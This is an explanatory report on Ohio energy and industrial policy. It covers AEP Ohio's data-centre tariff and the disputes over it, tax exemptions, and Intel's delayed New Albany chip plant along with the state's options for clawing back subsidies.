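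These amounts exclude riders, which are extra charges for particular costs such as transmission. AEP Ohio applies the same minimum demand to the riders. A real 100 MW site might well connect at transmission voltage, where there is no distribution demand charge and the riders make up most of the delivery bill. The dollar amounts would then differ, but the minimum demand would still be more than a third higher than under the old terms.

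The charge gives developers a reason to reserve only what they need. If the same company had reserved 50 MW, its minimum would have been 36.25 MW, so it would have paid only for the 40 MW it used.

### The argument over who should pay

PUCO's staff, the Consumers' Counsel and AEP Ohio all argued that whoever causes a cost should pay it. The commissioners agreed, and Zuckerman (2025) reported in *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs* that they found "a real, pending transmission constraint concern". They also expected the charge to make demand estimates more accurate, so that AEP Ohio would build lines of the right size. If a data centre pays an exit fee or forfeits its collateral, the settlement requires AEP Ohio to propose how to return the money to customers.

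One of the three main objections from the tech companies and the manufacturers was that the tariff discriminates against data centres. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Power Magazine that no industry should be singled out, and the manufacturers asked in their appeal which type of business would be next. The objection has some merit, because a steel mill that reserved 100 MW and used 40 would leave as much of a line idle as a data centre that did the same, yet its minimum would be lower, at 60%. AEP Ohio replied that data centres differ from other customers in their size and in how suddenly they add demand. That justifies a rule for very large new loads, but PUCO could have written one without naming an industry, as the rival settlement proposed.

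The manufacturers also said the evidence was weak, because AEP Ohio had never backed up its figure of 30,000 MW. They were right to doubt it, since most of those projects later disappeared. But in November 2025 the utility told applicants that it could not reliably serve any of the 13,023 MW under study until a new high-voltage line from Indiana, or something equivalent, was finished in about late 2031 (AEP Ohio, 2025). AEP wasn't neutral, because its own transmission planners did the study and an AEP venture had proposed the line. Still, the commissioners' finding that there weren't enough lines holds even with less than half of the original demand.

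The third objection, cited in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), was that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The association's expert witness gave this estimate in testimony, which PUCO rejected. The association gives no calculation for the estimate, and the earnings call it quotes as further evidence was about contractual minimums "predominantly in Indiana".

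PUCO upheld its order in early September 2025, rejecting a challenge from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the manufacturers. The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court on 3 November (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *OMA Asks Ohio Supreme Court to Overturn PUCO's Discriminatory Rate Plan Decision*, 2025). The Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff on 24 March 2026 (Scioto Post, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the tariff remains in force.

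### How far the queue shrank

AEP Ohio had counted about 30,000 MW of interest before the tariff. When it asked developers to pay for a study, they proposed 36 sites totalling 13,023 MW. They signed contracts for only 5,642 MW, 81% less than the original figure, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

AEP Ohio credits the tariff with filtering out speculative projects. This is convincing for the first drop, because a study cost at most $100,000, which is trivial for a serious data-centre developer. Anyone who wouldn't pay that, or didn't control any land, was probably never going to build. The manufacturers reply that the 30,000 MW was only a number for the media and that AEP never used it for planning, which could also be true.

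The second drop is harder to explain. Before the developers had to sign, AEP Ohio told them they would wait until late 2031 for power, and in some cases until 2033 or later. Some may have withdrawn because of the wait rather than the minimum charge, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

AEP Ohio had also signed 12,219 MW of data-centre contracts before the tariff existed, so about two-thirds of the contracted capacity is on the old terms, with a 60% minimum, no new collateral and no 12-year commitment. The old and new contracts total almost 18,000 MW, while the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers has recently been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW. If the older projects use much less power than they reserved, the tariff will do little to protect other customers from the cost.

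### Why bills have risen anyway

The tariff has probably had almost no effect on household bills so far. The 36 sites in the first round cannot connect before about late 2031, and their minimum charges start only when AEP Ohio is ready to supply them. Any savings for other customers would come mostly in the 2030s, because they wouldn't have to pay for lines that AEP Ohio doesn't build or that data centres pay for.

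Many Ohio consumers saw the supply part of their bill, which covers the electricity itself, rise by 10% to 35% in June 2025, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. That increase came the month before PUCO's order and was separate from AEP Ohio's tariff, which covers delivery.

Data centres affect capacity more directly than any other part of supply. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for Ohio and a large region around it, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. When PJM expects more demand, the price of capacity tends to rise, and customers throughout the region pay it, whichever state the new data centres are in. PUCO doesn't control this market, and AEP Ohio can't add supply because Ohio law bars it from owning power plants. AEP Ohio's study of the 36 sites did not examine their effect on wholesale prices.

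The tariff might make this problem worse. AEP (2025) told PJM in September to expect 11,100 MW of demand from the new data centres, which it calculated as 85% of the 13,000 MW under study. But the 85% rule determines what customers pay for and doesn't predict how much power they will use. The site in the example would pay for 82.5 MW and draw 40 MW. AEP also made the calculation before more than half of the capacity under study dropped out.

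The manufacturers said in early 2026 that AEP's forecast was still at least 3,300 MW too high and would raise capacity payments, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. This argument is stronger than the billions they cited without explanation. But the forecast probably doesn't explain current prices, because AEP expected the new sites to start drawing power only in 2031 and PJM's auctions cover just the next few years. An inflated forecast could do harm sooner by leading PJM to approve unnecessary transmission lines.

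### The August 2026 order on default supply

PUCO dealt with another supply risk on 5 August 2026. Ohio customers who don't choose an electricity supplier get the Standard Service Offer, which AEP Ohio buys for them at auction. A large data centre could leave its own supplier and switch to this default service whenever it was cheaper. Bidders in the auction would have to allow for this risk in their prices, and households would pay for it.

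A data centre on the tariff must now give AEP Ohio 180 days' notice before joining or returning to the default service. AEP Ohio then buys electricity for the data centre separately and charges it the full cost, as The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026) explains. If a data centre moves to the default service without notice, for instance because its supplier has failed, AEP Ohio takes collateral and buys power for it on the spot market until it can arrange a separate purchase.

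These interim rules cover existing data centres as well as new ones, so they apply to the 12,219 MW not subject to the 85% minimum. They keep households on the default rate from paying for data centres' energy, but they don't lower the regional capacity price, which those households still pay.

### The fight over the sales-tax exemption

While PUCO raised what data centres pay for the grid, the state kept exempting many of them from sales tax. The exemption cost $1.5 billion in 2025, according to The Columbus Focal's *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026).

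Disagreement over this tax break has also blocked other rules. On 10 June 2026 the General Assembly tried to pass a substitute version of HB 646 before its summer recess. The bill would have set new standards for data centres, but neither chamber had the votes. House Speaker Matt Huffman said that multibillion-dollar companies should not get exemptions, especially when many were coming to Ohio anyway under a contract from several years ago (The VW Independent's *Lawmakers fail to reach data center deal* (2026)). In August DeWine said the exemption was a matter for the next governor, now Acton (Donaldson's *DeWine* (2026)).

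A bipartisan Senate bill, SB 374, would ban new exemptions. It had its first hearing in late November 2026, with only weeks of the term left, and The Columbus Focal considered it unlikely to pass because some Republicans doubt that the state needs the revenue. Even if it passed, companies that already have an exemption would presumably keep it, so the state would not quickly recover the $1.5 billion.

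Two other pending bills would put more of the electricity rules into state law. HB 706 would set minimum requirements for data-centre customers, and SB 381 would require large data centres to get PUCO approval before connecting to the grid, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *The Cost of Your Cloud*.

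## How far Intel's Ohio chip plant has met its promises

Ohio took on much of the risk of delay in its deal with the chipmaker Intel, whereas under AEP Ohio's minimum charges data-centre companies bear that risk. The state paid Intel $600 million in 2023 towards two factories, and on Intel's current schedule both will miss the deadline in the grant agreement by more than a year.

### The 2022 bargain and the moving dates

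In January 2022 Intel announced that it would spend more than $20 billion on two chip factories in New Albany, north-east of Columbus. It broke ground that September, according to its press kit. The company promised 7,000 construction jobs and 3,000 permanent jobs, with a payroll for the permanent jobs of $405 million a year, or an average of $135,000 per worker. The first chips were due in 2025. Intel now expects the two factories, which it calls Ohio One, to cost $28 billion.

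| Date | Schedule |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Chips in 2025 |
| February 2024 | Intel drops the 2025 date; a later projection has both fabs finished in 2026–27 and running in 2027–28 |
| February 2025 | First fab finished in 2030 and running in 2030 or 2031; second finished in 2031 and running in 2032 |
| July 2025 | New chief executive Lip-Bu Tan slows construction again, without new dates |
| October 2026 | No change to the February 2025 dates |

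The projection for 2027–28 comes from Gov. DeWine's office, and the current dates come from Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025). By these dates, the first fab is five or six years late. The current dates are themselves uncertain, because Intel set them before Tan's slowdown. DeWine spoke to Tan that month and called him "very, very optimistic", but admitted that the dates were "up in the air", according to WYSU's *DeWine says Intel CEO is 'very optimistic' about Ohio plant* (2025).

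### Money promised and money paid

The largest grant came from the Biden administration, which agreed in November 2024 to give Intel up to $7.86 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds domestic chip manufacturing (Intel, 2024). Most of the other figures below come from Axios' *Intel's new timeline conflicts with promised deadline*, which describes the situation in early 2025.

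| Source | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Federal CHIPS Act award | Up to $7.86 billion, about $1.5 billion of it for Ohio | $2.2 billion by early 2025, for all four states |
| Ohio onshoring grant | $600 million | All of it |
| Ohio water reclamation grant | $300 million | Nothing by early 2025 |
| Ohio job creation tax credit | $475 million | Nothing by early 2025 |
| Ohio roads and infrastructure | About $300 million | Pays for public works, not Intel |
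| New Albany infrastructure | $180 million | Pays for public works, not Intel |

The four state items total about $1.7 billion, or roughly $560,000 for each permanent job, although WYSU (2025) put the state's original offer at $2 billion. If the jobs never come, only the $600 million is at real risk. Intel presumably has to create jobs before it can claim a job creation credit, and the roads have other users, including the Amazon, Google and Meta data centres in the same business park.

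Intel also planned to claim a federal tax credit worth up to 25% of its qualifying investment, a rate that Congress has since raised. If all $28 billion qualified, the credit would be worth at least $7 billion, more than ten times the state's grant.

### What the federal share purchase did to the conditions

The original federal contract, Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), paid out the grant as Intel reached milestones. Policy Matters Ohio, a research group that often criticises corporate subsidies, complained that the award lacked public, enforceable benchmarks. It also said Intel had committed to only one Ohio fab in the next few years, with a second possible by 2030 if there was enough demand. So the federal terms were already looser than the state's, which required both fabs by the end of 2028.

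In August 2025 the Trump administration replaced most of the grant with a share purchase. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. Of that, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for defence. The deal also cancelled the government's rights to take back the $2.2 billion it had already paid and to share in the projects' profits.

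Later that month Intel and the Commerce Department amended the 2024 contract to remove the project milestones. They kept some restrictions, such as those on using the money for dividends and share buybacks, but none of these requires Intel to build anything in Ohio by a particular date.

The federal government now makes money if Intel's share price rises, whether or not the New Albany fabs open. A slower schedule in Ohio could help the price by saving cash. Intel's shares had risen sharply by May 2026, so the share purchase looks good for federal taxpayers so far. Ohio received no shares for its $600 million, and its only protection is the clawback, the right to recover the subsidy if Intel misses agreed conditions.

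### Can Ohio get its $600 million back?

The grant provides $300 million for each fab and requires Intel to complete both by 31 December 2028, according to the Ohio Department of Development's *Ohio announces finalization of $600M onshoring incentive grant agreement with Intel*. When the state paid the money, the department said it could claw back funds if Intel missed its investment and job commitments. DeWine's office listed the targets for the same date as 3,000 Intel jobs, $405 million in annual payroll and more than $20 billion in fixed investment.

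Intel will almost certainly miss all of these. It plans to finish the first fab in 2030, and it won't need 3,000 permanent workers before the fab is running. Intel had spent a little over $5 billion by the end of 2025, including $1.4 billion that year. To reach $20 billion by the deadline, it would have to spend about $5 billion a year from 2026 to 2028, more than three times its 2025 rate.

Ohio can demand money back or agree to amend the contract, Axios reported after the February 2025 delay. Intel had not requested an amendment at that point. Mason Waldvogel, a spokesman for the development department, said Intel could request one up to a year before the deadline, so until the end of 2027. He also said construction timelines "are estimates and can be moved up". But to meet the deadline, Intel would have to finish the second fab at least two years early, and it has slowed construction further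 since he spoke.

There is no sign that Ohio has asked for any money back or that Intel has requested new terms. DeWine's spokesman Dan Tierney said in February 2024 that the state would claw back incentives only if Intel abandoned the project altogether (WYSU, *Intel says finish for first phase of Ohio megaproject will be later*, 2024). The governor's office had the same position a year later, when some legislators were calling for the state to recover funds (WYSU, *Despite layoffs and delays, DeWine says he has faith*, 2025).

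DeWine's position is a policy choice, and the agreement allows the state to be much tougher. His lieutenant governor, Husted, gave a different account in WYSU's *Federal CHIPS funds reinvigorate Intel project in Ohio* (2024), saying the state could recover its money if Intel failed to build the factories and hire the workers it had promised.

Ohio has good reasons to wait before demanding its $600 million back. The deadline hasn't passed, and Intel has put far more of its own money into the site than the state has. A demand might also push Intel, which is already careful with its cash, to build elsewhere. But if the state will act only when Intel abandons the project, Intel could keep a small crew on the site for years and owe nothing. Intel also benefits from delay because it has had the money since September 2023, and at 4% interest $600 million would earn $24 million a year.

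Bernie Moreno, a Republican US senator from Ohio, can't enforce the state's contract with Intel, but he has put public pressure on the company. In September 2025 he wrote to Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, demanding an updated timeline and an assessment of what the delays had cost Ohio's economy, and gave him ten days to reply. Intel answered that it remained committed to the project, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intel Affirms Plan for Ohio Project After US Senator's Pressure* (2025).

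Governor-elect Acton will make the decision. If Intel asks for more time, her administration will have its best chance to get something in return, such as interim targets with a partial repayment for each one Intel misses. If Intel doesn't ask, she will have to choose at the end of 2028 between demanding repayment and ignoring the breach.

### Why Intel slowed down

When Intel dropped its original 2025 target, it called the date "aggressive". Husted blamed slow federal funding and said the company had been "cash-starved". That may explain part of the first delay, but Intel announced its longest delay in February 2025, three months after it signed the federal award.

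Intel said that month that it wanted to match the start of production to "the needs of our business and broader market demand" and manage its capital responsibly. Tan, who took over in March 2025, said more bluntly that the company had invested too much too soon. Intel wanted Ohio One to serve its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, but in mid-2025 it still had no major outside customer for its most advanced manufacturing. DeWine accepted this explanation and said Tan had to "go out and sell now".

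Policy Matters Ohio sees the same events as Intel breaking promises it had made to secure hundreds of millions of dollars in state aid. Both accounts can be true. John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, said in WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) that the previous chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, had been much less disciplined about building capacity without customer commitments. If so, Intel was sensible to slow down, but the schedule it offered Ohio in 2022 depended on customers it didn't have. The state then paid the whole grant before either fab was above ground.

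### What is on the site

By February 2025, workers had finished the basement level of the first fab and begun the structure above it. In August 2026, a WYSU reporter saw heavy trucks and clear progress since the previous year, but could not judge the state of the buildings from outside the fence. Intel would not say how much of the construction was complete. New Albany's mayor, Sloan Spalding, said there had been "some slowdowns" but that work was picking up.

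Crews installed the first major structural truss on the first fab in October 2026, according to JobsOhio's *Intel in Ohio*. JobsOhio, the state's private economic development corporation, has an interest in good news because the Intel project, Ohio One, is its signature project, but a truss is easy to verify. The truss is an early step. ENR's *Intel Delays Completion of First Ohio Plant to 2030* reports that the project will have 2.5 million square feet of buildings, including 600,000 square feet of cleanroom, the dust-free space where chips are made.

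Work continued during the slowdown, with total hours worked rising from 6.4 million in January 2025 to 10 million by May 2026. That total is equivalent to an average of roughly 1,400 full-time workers since the groundbreaking, far below the 7,000 construction jobs Intel promised, although Intel may have been counting everyone who would work on the project at some point.

Intel says its total investment is closer to $7 billion if contract commitments are included, a quarter of the planned $28 billion. Much of the rest will be spent on chipmaking machines. Tim Bubb, a commissioner in Licking County, where the site is, told WYSU that as far as he knew Intel had not ordered the machines, and that they take about two years to arrive.

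At Fab 62, its newest fab in Arizona, Intel began installing machines in October 2026 and expects mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. If Ohio also needs two years from installation to production, plus two years for delivery, Intel would have to order machines by about the end of 2026 to start production by the end of 2030, or by the end of 2027 to start a year later. It could shorten the wait by moving machines from other sites. Even so, equipment orders would be better evidence that the project is on course than the installation of more trusses.

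### Whether the AI boom has changed the schedule

Intel said in February 2025 that it could speed up the Ohio fabs "if customer demand warrants". Demand has since risen sharply, largely because of AI. In July 2026 Intel reported quarterly revenue of more than $16 billion, up 25% from a year earlier. It told analysts that its main problem was now building enough capacity to meet demand, and that it would raise its capital spending for the year above $20 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling*).

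Intel's schedule for the Ohio plant has not changed. Intel reaffirmed to the state that production would start by 2031, according to Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* (2026), and in August it still described its deadlines as flexible and dependent on customers. The schedule was the same after the truss went up, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026).

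The most likely reason is that Ohio One is too far from completion to help with a shortage in 2026. Money spent in Arizona, where the building is already up, will produce chips years sooner. Intel also plans to start volume production with 14A, its next manufacturing process, in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*), at least two years before Ohio One could contribute. The shortage does suggest that Intel cut back too far. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) notes that the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

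Another company might use the site first. In July 2026 the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix denied that it was trying to acquire the campus (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix denies report it is pursuing deal for Intel's Ohio fab*). Two months later, Reuters reported that one option under discussion was for SK Hynix to lease space there, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix eyes Intel's Ohio fabs for US memory production* (2026). A lease would not contradict the denial, which covered only an acquisition.

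A tenant could bring chipmaking to New Albany sooner and share the cost. But Intel is the only recipient named in the Ohio Department of Development's grant agreement, and it made the commitments on jobs and investment. Before agreeing to any amendment, the state would need to decide whether SK Hynix's workers and machines count towards those commitments.
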